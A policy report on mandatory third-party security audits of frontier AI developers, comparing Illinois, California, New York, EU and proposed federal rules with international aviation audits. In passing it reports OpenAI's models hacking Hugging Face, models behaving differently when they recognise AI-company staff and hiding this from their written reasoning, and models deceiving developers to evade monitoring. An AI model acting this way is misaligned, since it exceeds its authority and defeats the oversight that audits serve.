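# Mandatory third-party security audits of frontier AI developers, and help for those who must pass them

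## What an audit of an AI developer is and what it is meant to solve

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an independent body checks whether the developer's safety and security practices meet a written standard. The auditor works from material the public cannot see, such as access logs, internal test results, records of decisions and interviews with staff. The audit is mandatory if a law requires the developer to undergo it. Outside audits are routine in finance, aviation and nuclear power but very new in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from researchers at universities, think tanks and testing organisations, says that auditing as it defines the term did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

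### The companies and the harms at issue

The audits concern frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the most capable level. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by performance, including any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. Legislators have chosen criteria that are easier to measure. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it puts heavier duties on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

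Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model produces useful output. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model and can run it without the restrictions its developer placed around it.

Most of the best-known developers have also published a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if the results are bad. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had one in May 2025. Each company writes its own framework and can change it.

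Audits are supposed to make several harms less likely. One is theft of a model's weights, which would give a criminal group or a hostile government a capable model with no safeguards. Another is misuse by customers, who can use a model to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon without stealing anything. A system may also act outside its developer's control. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's own models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI (Fortune, 2026). The Illinois statute reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for cases where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine a wider range of harms, including emotional dependence on chatbots and the encouragement of self-harm.

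### Audits, tests and certificates

People who write about AI use "audit", "evaluation" and "assessment" loosely, sometimes for the same activity. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a shared vocabulary from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, defines an audit more strictly, as a process of obtaining relevant information about something and judging objectively how far it fulfils specified requirements. The requirements must be specified beforehand, or the auditor cannot know which information to collect. Few settled requirements exist for AI developers. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) found that the field also had no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

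An evaluation, as most AI researchers use the word, measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find exploitable flaws in software or whether it deceives its users. The standards vocabulary calls this testing, and ISO gives the blood test as an everyday example. An auditor may well use the result, but it is only one piece of evidence. A developer could be storing a model's weights on a poorly secured server even if the model showed no knowledge of weapons in any test.

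Inspection means examining a thing directly to see whether it meets requirements. An auditor who checks the locks on a data centre's server cages is inspecting, and may do so as part of a larger audit. Certification may follow an audit. It is an independent body's formal statement that the requirements have been met. Anthropic, for example, holds a certificate for ISO 27001, a general standard for information security. An audit can also end with a list of failings and no certificate.

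It also matters who does the checking. In a first-party audit, the company checks itself. A second-party audit is done by somebody with an interest in using the product, such as a bank that examines an AI supplier before signing a contract. A third-party auditor is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product. Who controls the auditor matters more than who employs them. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant who performs an internal audit on the company's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. An external audit is therefore not always a third-party audit, although AI companies often use the two terms interchangeably.

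Government inspectors are hard to place in this scheme. ISO/IEC lists regulators who protect consumers among the second parties, while the draft of ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025) puts statutory audits and government agencies in the third-party category. The label matters little here, because a state inspectorate and a private firm can both be independent of the developer. This report uses "third party" for both.

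### Three questions about one rule

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires written approval from two managers before an employee copies model weights out of secure storage. The storage system logs every copy, and the company has announced that only 40 employees have the technical permission to make one.

An auditor can check whether the announcement was true by counting the accounts in the system that grants permissions, including those of contractors and automated processes. If there are 65, the announcement was false, even if the company believed it at the time. ISO/IEC calls this verification, the confirmation that a claim is truthful.

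The auditor separately checks whether the company followed its rule by drawing a sample of copies from the log and looking for two approvals behind each. The company might pass one check and fail the other, since exactly 40 people could have permission but several of them could have copied the weights with only one manager's approval. Homewood and colleagues call the check on rule-following a compliance review, and their proposal covers only that kind of check.

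Homewood and colleagues use a separate adequacy review to assess whether the rule was good enough. Even if every copy has its two approvals, both managers may sit in the same team and face the same deadline. An administrator who can edit the log can hide a copy. A rule about employees may not cover an AI agent that works with an employee's password. Forty people may be too many. The company's own documents can't settle these points, because the review is meant to test whether the rules in them are good enough. The auditor needs an external standard and enough experience of attacks to apply it.

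An audit that checks only compliance can give a clean result to a company with a poor rule, so readers need to know which questions the auditor asked.

### What the developer holds

All three questions are hard to answer from outside because the developer has nearly all the information needed. Homewood and colleagues describe an information asymmetry between the people who carry out a safety framework and almost everybody else. Even within the company, directors, senior managers and staff on other projects may have little idea whether the rules are in use. A chief executive can therefore give a false assurance in good faith.

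Audits also require expertise that few people have, and the developers employ a large share of those who do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because any role without one goes unexamined. Governments are not much better placed than private auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that most governments struggle to recruit and keep people with this expertise.

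Computing power is the least discussed part of the imbalance. Thorough testing of a frontier model takes a lot of it, and a developer that takes theft seriously will not let the weights leave its premises. So the tester works on machines that the developer owns or rents, through whatever connection the developer provides. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access. They could send the model questions and read its answers, like any customer, but could not look inside it.

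The developer also chooses what to show auditors. Contracts with outside testers are mostly private and made case by case, and according to Brundage and colleagues, they leave the developer with substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. Without lying, a company can shape what an auditor sees by offering its best-run team for interview, or by scheduling the visit before a risky release instead of after it. It can also hand over too many documents. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors chiefly need access to people.

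In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported that frontier models behaved differently depending on who they seemed to be talking to, and were more cautious with employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average. But Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, said that newer models' written reasoning no longer shows when they have recognised the user, which makes the change in behaviour harder to detect.

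A developer under commercial pressure has reason to use these advantages. Its safety teams can face demands to narrow their tests or sign off early so a product ships on time. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning of where this can lead. Regulators had left much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing.

### Why publication does not settle the matter

An obvious remedy is to make developers publish more. California has tried this with SB 53, a law in effect since January 2026 that requires major developers to publish a safety framework and keep to it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Within weeks, OpenAI and a watchdog were disputing whether the company had violated the law, as Nolan (2026) describes in detail in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

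OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's framework attaches special safeguards to that rating, against models that deceive their overseers or hide their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without them. OpenAI answered that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk coincides with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that the model had not shown such autonomy. The company conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and found them unambiguous.

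Both sides argued from public documents, which were not enough to settle the dispute. OpenAI's claim about autonomy relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts. An auditor could have reviewed the test results and questioned the experts. That would have helped only up to a point, because the same sentence in the framework would still have been unclear, and OpenAI itself says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, raised a problem of adequacy when he complained that the law sets a low standard, because a company may adopt any plan it likes as long as it is honest about it.

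Developers also cannot safely publish everything outsiders would need to check their claims. A description of weight storage detailed enough for outsiders to check would also help a thief steal the weights. Developers rightly withhold their analyses of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon for the same reason. Some models never reach the public because the developer uses them only internally. In such cases, an auditor can examine the secret material and give the public a conclusion to rely on.

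### Why a voluntary audit may miss the companies that matter

In September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Donald Trump that endorsed outside auditors. It carried no legal weight, although the president called it "morally binding", according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft and Amazon came to the meeting but did not sign. This shows that a company can decline, but it is not evidence that either had anything to hide.

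The six signatories were SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. In December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The White House described the auditor's task as to "monitor model safety" (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The companies' minimum standards for their own internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. Until those standards are set, the auditors will lack the specified requirements that an audit needs under the ISO/IEC definition.

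Brundage and colleagues give an economic reason to expect problems with voluntary audits. An audit costs money and staff time, so if only careful developers undergo one, less careful developers can make similar safety claims without the expense, and the public remains exposed to the least careful company in the industry. A company that expects to fail has the strongest motive to refuse an audit, or to agree to one so narrow that the company cannot fail.

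Voluntary schemes sometimes work. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, because some buyers avoid goods that lack trusted independent approval. Buyers of AI might do the same, and refusing an audit would then count against a developer. But buyers mainly want a product that works for them. The victims of a stolen or runaway model mostly have no part in the sale, and a model kept inside the company has no buyers who could press for an audit.

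The limited evidence for outside checks comes largely from willing participants. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Homewood and colleagues also cite research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. Both findings provide little evidence about how audits would work at a company that does not want to be audited.

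Requiring audits also has drawbacks. Homewood and colleagues observe that part of an audit's cost stays the same however narrow its scope, so it burdens small developers more than large ones. OpenAI has asked California for a stronger law, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that it has also endorsed a federal audit bill. An expert who spoke to Fortune thought the California request might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. Auditors can also leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that originated with an outside party.

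A more basic objection is that nobody can yet do these audits. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, sees real benefits in third-party assessment, but its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) concedes that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what the assessors want to measure. The objection has force for tests of model behaviour, but much less for the rule about copying weights, because auditors can already check whether two managers signed a form.

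A legal duty to be audited addresses developers' refusal to take part. Illinois was the first American state to impose one on frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Such a duty does not by itself give the auditor the developer's knowledge or computers, and it does not require anyone to fix the problems the auditor finds. Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, has argued that outside testers cannot change how companies behave without other tools (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*).

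The question is therefore how much a mandatory audit can verify when the audited company holds the information, the experts and the computing power, and how smaller developers and governments with few resources can meet its requirements. The report begins with the laws and bills, because they determine who must undergo an audit and against which requirements. It then covers aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits states on their safety and security oversight. The agency's programmes serve as a working model, and the report compares them with other international inspection schemes. The next sections follow the order of an audit, from writing a standard and choosing the auditor, through opening the files and testing the evidence, to reporting the faults and getting them corrected. The final sections cover help for smaller developers and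 for governments, and then the limits of what any such audit can establish.

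## What current laws and bills require

As of early December 2026, Illinois is the only American state with a law requiring frontier developers to undergo an outside audit, starting in 2028. California regulates AI auditors but does not require any frontier developer to hire one. New York and the European Union rely mainly on disclosure. Three proposals in Congress would go further, but none is law.

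### Which developers Illinois covers

The audit duty is in section 10(d) of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Public Act 104-0538, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. It applies to large frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The definition excludes government bodies, so the duty would not apply to a state-run laboratory.

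The Illinois General Assembly counted later training as well as the original run. Suppose a company spends 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives feedback on the results. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold, although neither stage would alone. The wording may also cover a company that fine-tunes somebody else's large model, because the original run counts towards the total.

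On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave a reason to doubt this threshold in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have contributed the most to recent gains in capability, so a fixed compute threshold will miss more and more capable models.

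The Illinois law probably still covers Anthropic. Kaplan wrote "most", which suggests that at least one model crossed the Act's threshold, and one is enough to make the company a frontier developer. But Section 10 requires a framework only for the company's frontier models, and a model trained below the threshold isn't a frontier model under the Act, however capable it is. An auditor could therefore do everything Illinois requires without looking at how Anthropic manages some of its most advanced systems. Anthropic may choose to apply its framework to all its models, but the Act doesn't require this.

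State officials may also find it hard to tell which models count. From 1 January 2027, every large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The Act requires the statement to include names, addresses, owners and contact people, but not training compute. The agency can ask for more information, but unless it does, it will have only outside estimates of compute, which Kaplan considers too high.

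### The auditor and the files

A developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The duty to have a framework starts on the same day, so an auditor working early in 2028 would have little history under Illinois law to examine. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish the results, so the first reports could appear late in 2028 or even in 2029.

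The developer chooses the auditor, and Illinois has no register or licence for such auditors. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing that phrase refers to written rules, but AI has no settled equivalent. The first auditors will therefore largely have to decide for themselves what a rigorous audit is.

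The Act forbids only two kinds of ties between a developer and its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The Act does not expressly stop an auditor from examining a system it helped design, or from putting someone who recently worked for the developer in charge of the audit.

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. A log of who copied model weights would surely qualify. But the clause doesn't expressly entitle the auditor to interview staff, run tests on a model or use the developer's computers. An auditor could reasonably argue that it can't assess internal controls without talking to the people who operate them, though a developer would have some room to disagree.

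Developers may also impose security protocols, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the premises and restricting note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. These restrictions are reasonable because an auditor's notes on how a company stores its weights would be worth stealing, but they may leave the auditor without evidence. For example, an auditor checking the rule that two managers must approve every copy of the weights might compare several hundred log entries with the approval forms in a company meeting room, find a dozen copies with one approval each, and leave with no record of them. If the developer later disputed the finding, the proof would be on the developer's own servers.

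### What the Illinois audit leaves out

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. If the developer has materially deviated from the requirements, the auditor must explain how and why, and include any recommendations for improvement. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must name the people who carried out the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the information they reviewed.

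Section 10 requires a large developer to publish and comply with a framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities and the security of unreleased weights. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The developer writes the framework itself, and the Act sets no minimum standard for protecting weights and no limit on how dangerous a model may be at release. Apart from the assessment of internal controls, the audit is therefore mostly a compliance review, as Homewood and colleagues define the term.

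Section 15 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, and to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reporting duties are outside the audit. The framework must cover how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so the auditor can check whether the developer followed that procedure. But the Act does not require anyone to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have, or reported on time, so a developer could conceal an incident from the state and still receive a clean audit.

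The list of reportable incidents is short. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A hack like the one OpenAI's models carried out on Hugging Face in July 2026 would be reportable only if it involved such deception or formed part of a catastrophe.

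The developer can also withhold parts of the auditor's report from the state. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. Officials may ask for access to the report, but the redactions still apply. The developer can redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

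The developer keeps the full audit report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report "in the possession of the Agency or the Attorney General" from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently expected that officials might sometimes hold one. However, Section 10 gives officials no right to obtain it. The Attorney General might get it through a lawsuit, but would have to decide whether to sue without having read the redacted passages, which are the most likely to justify suing.

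The agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or correct a false one. Only the Attorney General can seek the larger penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which are small sums for companies with revenue above $500 million. The larger penalties apply if a developer fails to have the audit done, publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. A critical audit report carries no penalty in itself, and the developer does not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations. But breaching the framework violates the Act, so the Attorney General can act on a breach the auditor documents if the passage is not redacted.

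### California regulates auditors without requiring audits

Illinois based its law's definitions and thresholds on California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found no equivalent to Illinois's audit requirement in either state's law.

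When the Governor of California (2025) announced SB 53, his office highlighted a channel for reporting safety incidents, protection for whistleblowers and a civil penalty that the state's Attorney General enforces. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the reasoning behind the law is that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so California trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims. These public checks are less developed than the rest of the plan, and the paper concludes that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

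California has made a start with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 creates a compulsory register for AI auditors. SB 813 adds an optional higher tier, in which the state's Government Operations Agency designates qualified auditors as independent verification organisations.

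AB 1405 applies to anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with California law. An auditor must pay an annual fee, list the state laws it audits under and describe its procedures. It may not review its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was materially responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. California-licensed accountants can meet most of these requirements by following their profession's rules.

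The law, as published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the auditor's report to describe the limits of the audit, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. Illinois has no such requirement. If a developer kept the auditor away from a system, the report would therefore reflect that. The weakness is that the auditor has to give the report only to the audited company, and no one has to publish it or send it to the state.

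SB 813 directs the agency to write criteria for designating verification organisations and procedures for suspending or removing them. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers don't have to hire such an organisation or undergo any audit to operate in California. As a modest incentive, a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system must treat an audit against a standard identified under the law as relevant but not conclusive.

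Legislators had considered a stronger version that would have set up a state commission on AI safety and directed the state to write minimum standards. Amendments of 24 August removed both provisions. BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed those amendments but thought a separate Californian scheme for verification organisations was premature.

California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed the day after the two auditor laws, does require independent audits, but of child safety at companies that operate companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

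### When the California register opens

Published accounts give different dates for the register because the rules have been revised. Early drafts of AB 1405 set a deadline of 1 January 2027. The enacted law moved the deadline to 1 January 2029 and prohibits unregistered people from offering or conducting covered audits from that date. On 18 September 2026, Newsom brought part of the timetable forward.

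The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the agency until 1 December 2027 to set up the register and begin issuing registration numbers. The separate section that prohibits unregistered audits, which the order does not mention, still takes effect in 2029. Auditors should therefore be able to register from December 2027 but will not have to for another 13 months. The order also moved the deadline for the SB 813 criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027.

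Illinois audits begin between these dates. An auditor who works on an Illinois audit in San Francisco may never need to register in California, because AB 1405 appears to cover only audits of compliance with California law. The SB 813 criteria could still be useful in Illinois, since they should be public eight months before the first audits there. An auditor with a California designation would also have some evidence of the competence that the Illinois statute requires but barely defines.

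### What followed the November deadline

The order also asked the agency to advise, by 16 November 2026, on whether California should go further. It named four possibilities:

- placing verification organisations inside the laboratories of large developers to conduct periodic audits;
- having them verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must file;
- requiring an emergency "kill switch" for frontier models and testing it regularly;
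- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include more cases in which a developer loses control of a model.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated the day of the deadline, and Newsom released it two days later. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), recommends that the state set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Four outside experts advised on the report, including Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

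These recommendations would close several gaps in the Illinois law. Verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state would license these organisations and could revoke their licences, and officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days now.

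None of this is binding. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". That promise doesn't mention audits, but in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin says he understands Becerra to support the whole plan.

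### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, the other model for the Illinois law, requires disclosure but not an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups it with SB 53 and parts of the European Union's AI Act. Under all three, developers assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them, through documents such as risk assessments, transparency reports and incident reports. Cooley sees the Illinois audit as a move from that approach to independent verification.

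The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute on other grounds. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would not meet the Illinois definition of a frontier model, but it would fall under the Act's heavier duties. Its provider would have to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

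The Act does not require the provider of such a model to hire an outside auditor. But it lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The Commission decides when an evaluation is needed. Providers can't count on one every year or choose who carries it out.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The code also lets small firms comply in simpler ways. The evaluators test what a model can do, so their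 work would not reveal whether managers had approved each copy of the weights.

### The federal proposals and the dispute with the states

The federal debate began on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have set duties for developers with a frontier model and at least $500 million in annual revenue. It would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, attacked that provision. BSA supported the draft.

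The two representatives then split the draft into 11 bills. The one on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House on 23 July. It would require developers to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that a new under secretary of commerce would license those organisations, and that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk".

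In September the bill was still in committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. Saxena (2026) also reported, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Trahan's office. The only American law that requires these audits could then be replaced by federal rules before its first audit.

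By December the position had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. None of the three would override stronger state laws, and all would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and allow the government to block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards.

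Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

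OpenAI endorsed mandatory audits in September 2026. Anthropic circulated its own draft federal bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder. When California published its recommendations a month later, Anthropic said it was encouraged by the progress on independent evaluation.

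President Trump's accord with six companies is a third option, which leaves the companies in control. Newsom has compared the federal approach to letting a fox guard a henhouse. Congress could still override the states. Wiblin reports that people in Washington consider this nearly impossible before the new Congress meets, and he thinks the votes would be hard to find afterwards. He thinks a court challenge is the bigger danger to California's rules.

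### Could a federal audit replace the Illinois one?

If state laws survive, a developer could face one audit under Illinois law and another under federal law. Section 17 of the Illinois Act addresses this by letting the state agency approve a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute. A developer that declares it will follow the approved federal rule is treated as complying with the Illinois Act to the extent that it follows that rule. If it breaks the federal rule, it also violates the Illinois Act, so the state's Attorney General could still sue.

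The agency can approve a federal rule only if the rule's standards for incident reporting are at least substantially equivalent to those of Illinois and it aims to deal with catastrophic risk in similar ways. The rule must also require independent third-party audits of the developer's catastrophic risk assessment and incident reporting. The Illinois audit doesn't cover incident reporting, so Section 17, read literally, would lead the agency to reject a federal audit that copied the Illinois clause word for word.

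An agency that wanted to approve a federal law could read this requirement more leniently. The federal audit requirements must be substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, "those required by this Act", and Illinois requires no audit of incident reporting, so the agency could argue that the federal law doesn't have to require one either. This reading is hard to reconcile with the plain mention of incident reporting in the same sentence, and a developer that relied on it would be taking a risk.

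No federal rule currently qualifies. Congress has passed none of the three proposals, and the accord with the president is not legally binding. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because it combines incident reporting with reviews by licensed outside organisations. According to WLRN, those reviews cover a company's practices and its response to the risks it detects. That could include checking whether the company reported its incidents, but the agency would want to see this in the text.

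The other two proposals are stricter in some respects but a worse fit. Under the MONITOR Act, the government would decide whether a developer could release a particular model, which is different from auditing how the company reports incidents. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the company, so they might see far more than an Illinois auditor. But the state's clause has the developer hire the auditor, so the agency would have to decide whether public officials count as independent third parties. The sponsors of any of the three proposals could remove most of the doubt by explicitly requiring an independent audit of incident reporting.

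The table sets out the position on 5 December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Who must undergo an audit | By whom | Against what | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Public Act 104-0538 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | A third party that the developer hires | Section 10, including the developer's own framework | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later; then yearly |
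| California, SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No frontier developer | Registered auditors, if a developer chooses an audit | Controls needed to comply with state law | No audit duty; auditors must register from 1 January 2029 |
| California, November 2026 recommendations | Large frontier developers | Licensed verification organisations, which the state might assign | Baseline standards set by the state | Not law |
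| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable | No audit duty |
| European Union, AI Act | Nobody routinely; the Commission may evaluate a model | The Commission or experts it appoints | The Act's duties for general-purpose models | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| European Union, Code of Practice | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk, for model tests only and with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | The code's commitments on model evaluation | Voluntary; published in July 2025 |
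| FRONTIER Act | Developers of frontier models | Independent organisations with a federal licence | The developer's risk practices; no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Developers that want to release an advanced model | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The conditions for approval | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers of advanced AI | Government evaluators inside the company | The new regulator's evaluations | Discussion draft; most measures would start after 18 months |

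## How the international aviation audits work

Illinois leaves its first auditors to work out most of their method, while aviation has had a written one for more than 25 years. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets common standards for its 193 member states and runs two programmes to check whether the states apply them. The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP), which began in 1999, is meant to prevent accidents. The Universal Security Audit Programme (USAP), which began in 2002, is meant to prevent deliberate attacks, such as hijackings.

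### Audits of governments, not airlines

Both programmes audit states. ICAO stresses that its safety audits cover the government authority responsible for civil aviation and that it does not directly audit airlines or other aviation businesses. The auditors check whether a country has aviation laws, enough trained inspectors and a way to make airlines fix the faults those inspectors find. Security auditors visit airports, but they treat what they see there as evidence about the state. The nearest equivalent in AI would be an audit of the Illinois agency that administers the new law, not of OpenAI or Anthropic.

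Before 2002, ICAO evaluated security only in states that agreed to it. According to ICAO's *Background and Evolution*, these evaluations revealed a significant shortfall in compliance worldwide. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, ICAO replaced them with the security programme, designed to cover every member state.

*The First Cycle of USAP Audits and Follow-up Visits* records that ICAO audited 181 states between 2002 and 2007. United Nations security restrictions kept the auditors out of nine others. By 2009, ICAO had made 172 follow-up visits, which found significant improvement but also substantial work still to do. ICAO did not revisit some states because they had submitted no plan for correcting their faults or had made no progress on one, so the reported improvement leaves out some of the worst cases.

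### How auditors score a state

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* divides a state's oversight into eight "critical elements". The first five cover what a state must set up, such as an aviation law, an authority with enough money, and qualified technical staff. The last three require the state to use these to license and certify operators, keep them under surveillance, and resolve the safety problems it discovers.

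Auditors break the elements down into protocol questions and mark each one as satisfactory or not satisfactory. The edition in use from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions. A state's score, which ICAO calls effective implementation, is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. Suppose 40 questions don't apply to a country because it builds no aircraft. If the auditors mark 510 of the remaining 750 as satisfactory, the country scores 68%, which is about the world average.

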